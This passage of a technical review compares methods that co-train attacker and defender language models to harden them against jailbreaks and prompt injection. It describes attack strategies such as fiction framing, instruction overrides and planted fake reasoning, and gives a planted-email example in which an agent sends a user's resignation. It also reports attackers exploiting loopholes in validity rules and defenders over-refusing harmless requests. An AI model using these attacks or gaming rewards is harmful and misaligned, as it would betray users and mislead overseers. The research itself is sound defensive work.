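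It therefore makes more sense to save checkpoints that use different strategies than to save one every few updates. By the end of Tava's Run 1, the attacker was using mostly fiction, so saving several checkpoints from that stage would add little over saving one. A trainer could keep a new checkpoint only if its mix of attack families, or its row in the payoff table, differs clearly from those of the checkpoints already saved.

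CoER's results on AgentLAB, an external benchmark, show that a population of attackers from one training run can give a misleading picture of a defender's robustness. The final stage of training cut the attack success rate (ASR) of CoER's own attacker from 25.8% to 0.2%. On AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and aimed them at kinds of goals absent from training, the same stage lowered ASR only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The tasks and the attack procedure also differed, so the gap isn't entirely due to the attacker. But Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers built on a different base model might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

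## Separating the two models and using several defenders

The attacker's diversity depends not only on its reward but also on whether it shares weights with the defender and how many different defenders it faces. Sharing weights saves memory, but an update meant for one role also changes the other. Training against a single defender is simple, but the attacker can settle on whatever beats that one model.

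### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, the same language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. In both roles, the model first writes reasoning that its opponent never sees, so the attacker can plan how to disguise the prompt without revealing the plan.

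The WildGuard classifier judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The attacker receives the exact opposite of both rewards. It also earns a reward for keeping the seed's intent, which discourages it from turning harmless seeds into harmful requests.

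The attacker and defender share weights but have opposite rewards, so the trainer normalises the advantages separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important. Because the weights are shared, the method needs no more GPU memory than training a defender on fixed prompts. It takes about 45% longer because the model also has to write the attacks.

### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

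Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the defender replies safely to every prompt at an equilibrium. In this version, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 or more for a safe reply, and exactly 0 for a refusal.

To prove this, suppose one prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. A defender that refused everything would get 0, so the original defender could gain by switching to that strategy, which means the pair was not at an equilibrium.

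The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium or that the defender will be useful, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that always refusing can be an equilibrium too. If the attacker sends only requests for which no safe reply earns more than 0, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0. An ideal defender, which refuses only harmful requests and helps with the rest, would be much more useful to users, but it also earns 0 against this attacker.

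Self-RedTeam's actual rewards discourage constant refusal, since the attacker has to keep harmless seeds harmless and the defender loses reward for refusing them. Liu and colleagues treat these rules as constraints on the players and argue that the theorem still applies. However, its proof relied on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. The proof could use another defender, but that defender would have to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones safely, so the guarantee would assume that the model can be the kind of defender that training is meant to produce.

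### Why self-play can look diverse when other attackers collapse

Liu and colleagues reported that self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed narrative, in 214 of 248 attacks (86%). In self-play, the three most common tactics each made up between 24% and 30% of attacks. By the end of training, only about 60% of the fixed-defender attacker's rewrites kept the seed's intent. For example, it wrote about disinformation campaigns in response to unrelated seeds.

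In Tava's study, by contrast, co-trained attackers lost more than a third of their variety. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the different baselines, because Tava compared each attacker with its untrained self, while the 17.8% compares one trained attacker with another. Suppose an untrained attacker uses eight strategies, self-play reduces them to five, and training against a fixed defender reduces them to two. The self-play attacker has lost three strategies but still uses more than twice as many as the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

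The baseline doesn't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues also compared against an untrained attacker, a Llama model with its refusals removed. Average embedding distance rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.866. But Tava compared attacks on the same goal, whereas this average appears to cover seeds on many topics. Differences in topic probably account for much of the distance, so an attacker could use one strategy for every seed and still score well. Labelling the untrained attacker's tactics would have given a better comparison, but the published labels cover only the two trained attackers.

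As further evidence, the trained attacks are much less predictable to the untrained model than its own attacks, with a perplexity of up to 24.7 compared with 8.6. (The main text attributes the 8.6 to the fixed-defender attacker, but the appendix attributes it to the untrained model.) A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so almost any change in style would raise the perplexity.

Co-training alone was also not enough to keep the attacks diverse. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, less diverse even than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues attribute the diversity to co-evolution rather than to any particular ingredient, but this result suggests that the reasoning step matters at least as much.

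### How much safer the self-play defender is

The ablations compare self-play with training the same defender on fixed prompts. Both versions in the table also trained on ordinary helpful conversations to protect their general abilities. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), given as a share of test prompts.

| Model | Test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
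| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped on WildJailbreak, the source of the training seeds, but was no better than fixed prompts on DAN. Without the helpful conversations, self-play beat fixed prompts on DAN for both Qwen models, reaching 5.8% and 4.0%, but not for Llama. Dropping those conversations also greatly reduced general quality. The 14B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 36.9% before training to 21.0%.

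The self-play defenders in the table still answered 94% to 98% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The private reasoning seems to matter here too, at least for Llama. A version without it answered only 53%, though that version also trained without the helpful conversations.

Scores for Self-RedTeam vary a great deal between research groups. These are the results on DAN for the 7B Qwen defender:

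| Who tested it | Before training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 61.3% | 42.3% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 39.3% | 36.6% |
| *MAGIC* | 32.7% | 32.3% |

The improvement ranges from almost nothing to 19 percentage points. The groups used different judges and settings, so methods' scores are comparable only within one group's evaluation.

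### How one role's update moves the other

La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Let y_A be the attack, y_D the reply, r the defender's reward and π the model's probability of writing a text. The combined update follows the average of

r × (∇ ln π(y_D | y_A) − ∇ ln π(y_A))

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. The first term trains the defender by making well-rewarded replies more probable. The second trains the attacker by making failed attacks less probable and successful ones more probable.

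Call the average directions of these two terms g_D and g_A. If the roles share weights, a defender step of size η also shifts the attacker's objective by about

η × (g_A · g_D)

where the dot marks the dot product of the two directions. (The attacker also loses reward simply because the defender has improved, but that would happen with separate models too.)

Suppose the model had only two weights, with g_A = (1, 0) and g_D = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is −0.6, so each defender step undoes part of what the attacker has learned. If g_D were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the dot product would be +0.6 and the defender's training would improve the attacker. If each role has its own weights, the two directions have no coordinates in common, so their dot product is always zero.

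La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two roles' updates conflict, and that the model settles into a compromise where it performs neither role well. They call this self-consistency, because the model learns to avoid writing prompts that it already handles well. But an attacker with its own weights would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. The effect specific to shared weights depends on the dot product of the two roles' updates, which can be positive or negative, and they did not measure it during training. The two roles also have different instructions, so a large model may use partly different weights for each.

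Liu and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, 25% of its outputs were refusals to write an attack. They suggest that the model's safety training can leak into the attacker's role through the shared weights. The refusal rate was at most 0.11% in the three Qwen models, so the problem depends heavily on the base model.

### Separate adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called anchored bipolicy self-play, which freezes the base model and trains a separate LoRA correction for each role. Updating the defender's correction therefore can't alter the attacker's. The corrections are small. The largest pair they trained added about 250 million parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model.

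They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, first against the untrained Qwen model and then against each other's defenders. GPT-5.4 judged the replies.

| Attacker | Defender | ASR, 3B models | ASR, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Untrained | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Untrained | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |
| Shared weights | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |

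The first two rows are the clearest evidence, because both attackers face the same defender and the one with its own adapter succeeds about twice as often or more. In the last two rows, both the attacker and the defender differ. La Malfa and colleagues interpret these rows as showing that the shared-weight defender is more permissive, but a stronger attacker could produce the same gap. Part of the difference at 3B comes from basic competence, since the shared-weight attacker often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of writing the prompt.

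The experiment also changed more than whether the attacker and defender share weights. Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the new method updates only small adapters. Isolating the effect of separation would also require training a single shared adapter, which the published comparison doesn't include.

The separate adapters did little to make the attacks more diverse in meaning. The average cosine similarity between attacks rose from 0.28 to 0.31 at 3B, fell from 0.24 to 0.20 at 7B, and hardly changed at 14B. Self-BLEU fell at all three sizes, so the wording became more varied, but the attacks also became longer, almost four times as long at 3B. A stronger attacker is useful, but these results are no reason to expect it to produce more attack families.

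The benefit of separate adapters on safety tests depended on model size. DAN attacks succeeded against the 3B defender 32% of the time, compared with 60% for Self-RedTeam. At 7B and 14B, the two methods were within a few points of each other on DAN, and separate adapters did slightly worse on WildJailbreak. Training could also collapse. One 7B run with a larger adapter had collapsed by step 100, and collapsed models sometimes produced only exclamation marks.

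### Separate models

*MAGIC* uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and trains each with GRPO while the other stays frozen. Before co-training, the attacker learns to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gives it some initial variety and stops it from refusing to write attacks.

*MAGIC* also proves a slightly stronger guarantee than Self-RedTeam's. In Self-RedTeam's equilibrium, a defender that replies at random only has to do well on average. It could give a helpful reply scoring 0.5 nine times out of ten and an unsafe one scoring −1 the tenth time, and still average 0.35. *MAGIC* uses an equilibrium that requires the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, which rules out the occasional unsafe reply. As with the earlier theorem, real training only approximates this equilibrium.

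In *MAGIC*'s own tests, its 7B defender had an attack success rate of 4.3% on DAN, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. It answered 96.8% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts, almost as many as Self-RedTeam (98.0%). The lower attack success rate may be due to separate weights, but the attacker's head start and the judge are also possible causes. *MAGIC* trained its defender with the same classifier that scored most of the tests, while Self-RedTeam trained with a different one.

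The ablations show how hard it is to rank such defenders by ASR alone:

| Version, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, WildJailbreak | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Base model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
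| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method has the highest ASR of the four trained versions. It is also the only one that stayed helpful on both kinds of harmless prompt, so the others' lower ASRs are probably partly due to over-refusal.

The evidence on diversity consists of examples in *MAGIC* of attacks that combine strategies in ways the imitation data did not, such as role play with translation into French. *MAGIC* doesn't report how common these attacks are or how many strategies the attacker kept. It correctly argues that diversity alone doesn't show that an attacker is effective, but an effective attacker may also use only a narrow range of strategies.

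According to La Malfa and colleagues, *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds an evaluator as a third role to make co-training more stable. A better evaluator would reduce the reward for attacks that succeed only because they are misjudged, but it would not by itself give the attacker an incentive to use several strategies.

### A training round in GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, combines separate models with a varied set of defenders. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained against earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. Most of the training was on prompt injections. In each round, the trainer does the following:

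1. Choose a task and one of the defenders.
2. Choose a place for the attack, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on that defender, read the results and revise. Only the final version counts.
4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid one earns 0.
5. Insert the attack into the defender's task and let the defender continue from there.
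6. Score whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Update the attacker and the defender.

The third step makes GPT-Red quite different from the attackers in most earlier studies, which submit an attack without trying it first. Wallace and colleagues tested the step with an untrained attacker and found that, for the same number of queries, revising one attack based on earlier results succeeded more often than making independent attempts.

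The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that a real adversary could not. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own configuration. Programs and language models reject attacks that break these rules, and sometimes attacks that are too long or in the wrong format. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly write. They also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it.

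The checks didn't remove every loophole, and in some early experiments attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. For example, if the instructions banned Unicode symbols, an attacker could ask for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Attacks like this add variety but contribute little to a defender's training.

During training, the attacker's success rate against a given defender dipped whenever the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override instructions. Its later attacks were more elaborate, such as planted text written to pass as the defender's own reasoning.

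### One defender compared with several

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies. They say that including many defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. They give no figures for how diverse the attacks were in the single-defender runs or how many of those runs collapsed.

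In a related test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for each defender were then replayed against the other eight. The successful attacks did not always transfer, so GPT-Red had adapted them to particular defenders to some extent.

This test is weaker evidence about strategies. An attack can fail on a second model because its wording suits only the first, even if the same strategy would work on both in other words. The test also lacked an attacker trained against one defender for comparison. That comparison would require training one attacker against a single defender and another against nine, with the same total number of attacks, then counting the strategies each uses successfully.

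Wallace and colleagues also tried training attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse. The paper doesn't show the data for this either, but the result agrees with Self-RedTeam, where the attacker trained against a fixed defender was also narrow.

In controlled experiments on direct prompt injections, training both sides also produced better defenders. Defenders that faced a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than those that faced a frozen attacker, even one that could test its drafts, and were the most robust overall. This supports co-training, but the self-play attacker could have helped because it was stronger, not because its attacks were more varied. The claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse is based on reading them.

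### GPT-Red against people, and GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Given a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attacks. It did better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would never produce.

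GPT-Red also got further than GPT-5.5 on ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks. The two were about equal on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

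OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 and tested the result on several kinds of held-out material:

| Test | What is new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks | Harder attacks from the same attacker | Over 50% resisted |
| One dataset held out from each domain | Tasks and scenarios | Over 50% resisted |
| Agentic coding | A whole domain | Over 50% resisted |
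| New GPT-Red attacks on the contest scenarios | Scenarios, with an attacker that adapts | ASR below 4% |
| Human attacks from the contest | Human authors | All resisted, after correcting one grading error |

The best result in the first three rows was 89%. The paper also reports that GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the defender's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

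The agentic coding result is probably the most informative about generalisation, since GPT-5.6 saw no attacks from that domain in training. The test in the first row is less demanding than it sounds because Wallace and colleagues split the attacks by how often they succeeded, not by how they worked. The weaker half used in training may therefore contain the same strategies as the stronger half used in the test. None of these tests clearly keeps a whole family of attacks out of training.

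It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and every model since GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The paper includes no version of GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks. It lists over-refusal among the things to measure but gives no figures for it. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks, so the results apply mainly to prompt injections in text.

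### When varied defenders keep an attacker diverse

A varied set of defenders helps when no single attack beats all of them. Suppose three defenders each have a different weakness, with these made-up success rates:

| Attack family | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 90% | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Code | 20% | 90% | 20% | 43% |
| Claims of authority | 20% | 20% | 90% | 43% |

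An attacker that always uses fiction succeeds 43% of the time. One that tests a draft from each family and submits the best can succeed up to 90% of the time. The ordinary success reward therefore favours an attacker that knows all three families, even without a novelty bonus. Against Defender 1 alone, fiction already succeeds 90% of the time, so knowing the other two families adds nothing.

The advantage disappears if the defenders share a weakness. If a fourth attack family succeeded 85% of the time against every defender, an attacker that used only this family would be five points short of the best possible result and wouldn't need any queries for testing. If the fourth family succeeded 95% of the time, there would be no reason to use any other.

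Different defenders are likely to share weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues say that attacks imitating the defender's reasoning work reliably against a wide range of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' narrow attacker also did well against models it had never trained on. A defender that is still training can learn to block such an attack, but against a frozen defender the attack will keep earning reward for the whole run.

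The attacker also needs some way to tell the defenders apart. If it has to submit an attack without first testing a draft, each of the three families in the table succeeds 43% of the time on average, and knowing several gives it no advantage over knowing one. Uneven sampling has a similar effect. If 90% of the training is against Defender 1, an attacker that always uses fiction succeeds 83% of the time. If all the defenders train on the same pool of attacks, they may lose the differences that made the attacker vary its approach.

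A diverse attacker may still not benefit the defender that will be deployed. In the example, an attacker that adapts to its opponent sends Defender 1 only fiction attacks. The trainer could fix this by replaying attacks that worked on the other defenders. About 20% of those would succeed against Defender 1, and they would come from the two families it otherwise never receives.

The same replays show whether the set of defenders is varied enough. The trainer can compare the best single family's average success rate with the average when the attacker uses the best family for each defender. In the first table these are 43% and 90%. If the two rates are close, adding more defenders of the same kind won't help, and the trainer should look for models with different pretraining or safety training. Replaying 208 attacks against nine defenders takes 1,872 attempts, slightly more than one of Tava's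 attacker updates takes.

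## Training the defender on the attacks

A trainer can lose the attacker's variety when assembling the defender's training batches. If most successful attacks use a fictional framing and the trainer samples from them at random, the defender trains on few attacks of any other kind.

### Mixing attacks with harmless requests

A defender can block attacks framed as fiction by refusing all requests for fiction. If the batch contains as many harmless fiction requests as attacks framed as fiction, refusing them all is wrong half the time. The harmless requests should therefore come in the same styles as the attacks, and in similar proportions.

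*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. Its attacker started without any jailbreak templates and settled largely on fictional framings. The defender's final training examples were one third refusals of these attacks, one third refusals of plain harmful requests, and one third helpful answers to ordinary requests. The trained defender, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But it answered only 44% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. Of the 25 safe prompts that involved games or fiction, it answered only 2. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff because real jailbreaks so often use fiction, but it would leave the model of little use to novelists.

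In AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the attacker rewrites both harmful requests and matching harmless ones. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, where deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of an answer. The attacker's rewards are deliberately not the exact opposite of the defender's. If they were, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

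AdvGame's over-refusal results depend on the model and the test:

| Harmless prompts answered | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that resemble jailbreaks | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| XSTest | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |

Someone who tested the Llama defender only on XSTest would have concluded that training had reduced over-refusal.

### How the defender learns from an attack

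AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models with a form of DPO. The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two versions using only those replies, so an attack gets no credit for working only on the defender's worse reply.

The paper gives two reasons for using preference learning instead of GRPO. First, GRPO needs a numerical score for every reply, but language-model judges are better at choosing between two replies than at scoring one. Second, GRPO works best on text that the current model has just written, whereas preference learning can use text from other versions of the model. AdvGame generates its training text with versions of the two models whose weights are a running average, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights.

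When the Qwen defender was trained with GRPO, 14.9% of the HarmBench attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.7% for the standard version. A version that kept preference learning but scored replies one at a time did almost as badly, at 14.1%. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the judge scores replies, and the paper doesn't claim that GRPO is always worse.

The standard Qwen defender also resisted attackers that adapt to it fairly well. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench goals fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%. GCG's strings are mostly unreadable, whereas AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language.

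GRPO also gets no learning signal from attacks that beat the defender every time. Markasserithodi and colleagues had this problem with their attacker's rewrites, all of which worked on the original model. GRPO alone got the defender to refuse 48% of them. The researchers then added imitation, which lets the defender learn from the most reliable attacks too. They sampled many replies to each attack at a high temperature and trained the defender to imitate the best refusal. If the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

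### Weighting the attack families

Suppose a trainer has 100 successful attacks, in about the same mix as Tava's last three batches, and draws 100 training examples from them. The numbers of attempts are made up:

| Family | Successes / attempts | Current ASR | Examples, by frequency | Examples, evenly by family | Examples, by current ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 63 / 90 | 70% | 63 | 20 | 35 |
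| Change of format | 16 / 40 | 40% | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Invented backstory | 11 / 22 | 50% | 11 | 20 | 25 |
| Overriding instructions | 8 / 40 | 20% | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Role play | 2 / 10 | 20% | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Sampling by frequency gives the defender almost no training signal on role play. Sampling evenly gives role play 20 examples, but these are ten copies of each of two attacks, so the defender may just memorise those two texts. Sampling by current ASR relies on estimates that can be very uncertain. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate for role play could be from about 6% to 51%.

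Collecting more role-play attacks is better than copying the two already collected. At its usual mix, the attacker would need about 2,020 attempts to produce 20 successful role-play attacks. If the trainer instructs it to use role play and the success rate stays at 20%, it needs about 100. A sensible default would be to sample evenly across families, use no attack more than three times, and request new attacks for any family that runs short. The resulting mix depends on how the families are listed, since a list that splits fiction into four families gives it four shares.

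None of the four co-training methods in this section balances its batches by attack family. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, come closest to addressing the problem, but they weight attacks by how much the defender's results vary. Their attacker writes whole tasks for a tool-using agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. It writes five tasks from each starting idea, and the defender attempts each task eight times. Every attempt earns +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average. If σ is the standard deviation of the defender's eight rewards on a task, then

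weight = 1 + 0.5 × (σ − mean σ) ÷ largest |σ − mean σ|

where the mean and the largest value are taken over the five tasks. If their standard deviations are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.6 and the weights are 0.79, 0.79, 0.79, 1.14 and 1.5. These multiply the advantages of both models. The attacker therefore gets more credit for tasks that the defender sometimes handles well, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. An attack that works all eight times has a σ of zero and loses weight, so this rule is no substitute for imitation.

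### Replaying old attacks

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay old attacks so the defender doesn't forget how to block them. Their method, Safety Self-Play, uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the trainer converts this score to a defender reward from 1 down to 0. Attacks that leave the defender with a reward below 0.5 go into a pool. A separate pool holds the goals the attacker failed to achieve.

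Each pooled attack has a replay priority:

priority = (1 − r) + √2 × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here r is the defender's latest reward on that attack, N is the number of attacks in the pool and n is the number of times the trainer has replayed this one. The pool levelled off at about 80 attacks. At that size, the second term is 2.96 for an attack that has never been replayed and 2.09 after one replay. The first term is either 0.75 or 1, because only those values keep an attack in the pool, so the rule mostly picks the attacks that the trainer has replayed least.

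The ablation compares no replay, replay with random sampling, and replay by priority. The figures are ASR averaged over six attack methods:

| Defender | No replay | Random replay | Replay by priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Replay helped on all four models, but most of the drop in ASR came from self-play. The untrained Qwen model had an average ASR of 78%, and self-play without replay cut this to 5.1%. The method adds replayed attacks to the new ones, so the versions without replay probably trained on fewer examples. In the same study, splitting the attacker and defender into separate models raised Qwen's average ASR to 6.2%, which goes against La Malfa and colleagues' case for separate weights.

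Wang, Wang and colleagues also compare reward curves. Without the pool, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirror each other and swing around 0.5. They attribute this pattern to repeated forgetting, but the two rewards add up to 1 on every attack, so the curves would mirror each other even without forgetting.

The pool discards an attack as soon as the defender's reward on it reaches 0.5. An attack that still works 40% of the time therefore has a 60% chance of being discarded after its next replay, and it returns only if the attacker writes it again. Retesting blocked attacks occasionally would be safer than deleting them, as with dead cells in an archive. With DPO, the trainer should also generate new replies to old attacks, because the current defender might never write the stored replies.

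Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful requests, so the defender may also learn to refuse harmless ones. The Qwen defender refused 25% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The four other defences in the comparison all refused more, but the paper gives no figure for the untrained model.

### How often to update each model

AdvGame and AgentSafeEvo update both models at every step, Bullwinkel and colleagues switch between the models every ten steps, and Markasserithodi and colleagues finish training the attacker before they start on the defender. Training each model for longer before switching gives the defender time to overfit to one version of the attacker, while switching more often keeps changing which attacks earn a reward. There is little evidence about how often to switch, since the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear difference between one step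 and ten.

The evidence that the attacker should keep learning is much better. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared a fixed attacker with a co-evolving one, using Qwen3-8B for both roles. The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout, so the comparison isn't between new attacks and a set of old ones.

| | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Co-evolving attacker | Co-evolving, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
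| ASR, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| ASR, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy, ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy, ToolHop | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

The first two rows are safety benchmarks for tool-using agents. ALFWorld tests planning in a simulated household, and ToolHop tests answering questions that need several tools in sequence. Co-evolution improved every result, but Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't measure the attacker's diversity, so the gains may come from stronger attacks rather than more varied ones.

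They also tested attackers from several stages of the run against defenders from several stages. Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the early ones, so there was no sign of forgetting. The final attacker succeeded 93% of the time against the untrained defender and still succeeded 50% of the time against the final one.

In AdvGame, the benefit of training the attacker depended on the benchmark. When the defender trained against an attacker that never learned to succeed, the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench.

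A trainer could use ASR to decide when to switch between training the defender and training the attacker. For example, the defender could train until the current attacker's ASR on new attempts falls to 20%, and then the attacker could train. If attempts are independent, about 97% of groups of 16 attacks contain both a success and a failure at an ASR of 20%. At an ASR of 1%, only 15% do, so the attacker has little to learn from.

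### Which checkpoint to keep

The last checkpoint is not necessarily the best, and the training rewards are a poor guide to which one is. When AdvGame's judge scored replies one at a time, the validation rewards looked better for both models, but the defender did worse on the safety tests. The rewards weren't comparable because they came from different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the attack reward only to decide when to stop training. AdvGame returns a running average of the weights, so its result depends less on any single training step.

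Average ASR can also favour the wrong checkpoint. Suppose checkpoint A has an ASR of 50% on role play and 5% on the other four families, while checkpoint B has 15% on all five. A looks much better than B when the families are weighted by the frequencies in the example above, because its average is 5.9%. With equal weights, the difference is only 14% against 15%. An adversary who tries all five families would find A far easier to beat, so the trainer should compare checkpoints by the family with the highest ASR.

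A defender with a low ASR can also be less useful. When AgentSafeEvo applied its weights only to the attacker's updates, ASR on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 14.1%, the lowest of any version, but accuracy on ALFWorld was 29.1%, slightly below the untrained model's. To avoid this, a trainer can set a limit on over-refusal and a minimum score on ordinary tasks, then choose the checkpoint with the lowest worst-family ASR among those that meet both.

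A defender chosen from many candidates can meet a limit on refusals of harmless requests during selection, then exceed it on new questions. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had a coding agent restore refusals to a Gemma model from which they had been removed. The agent trained dozens of candidates and tested them on the same development questions. The rules excluded any candidate that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. On new questions, the chosen candidate raised the rate of these refusals from 0% to 7.2%. The new set had only 116 harmless questions, which gives a margin of error of about five points, so the overshoot could be chance. Still, the more candidates someone compares on one set of questions, the more likely the winner was partly lucky, so it makes sense to use a stricter limit during selection and check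 the winner on fresh questions.

### Patching loops in products

Companies also retrain models after release when they find a new class of attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type for the user. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning tests draft attacks in a simulator and reads the agent's private reasoning before submitting a final version. In one case, the attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

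When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritising attacks that currently work. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. By December 2025, one such round had produced a new model for all Atlas users. OpenAI's post gives no success rates or over-refusal figures. Prioritising attacks that currently work resembles sampling by current attack success rate, so the loop needs regular tests on attacks from earlier rounds.

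Anthropic's Anvil system, built on Claude, automates the search for attacks. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human bug-bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological-weapons misuse. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives the same result for Anvil and adds that it broke through the safeguards in all 24 cybersecurity tests within 3.5 hours.

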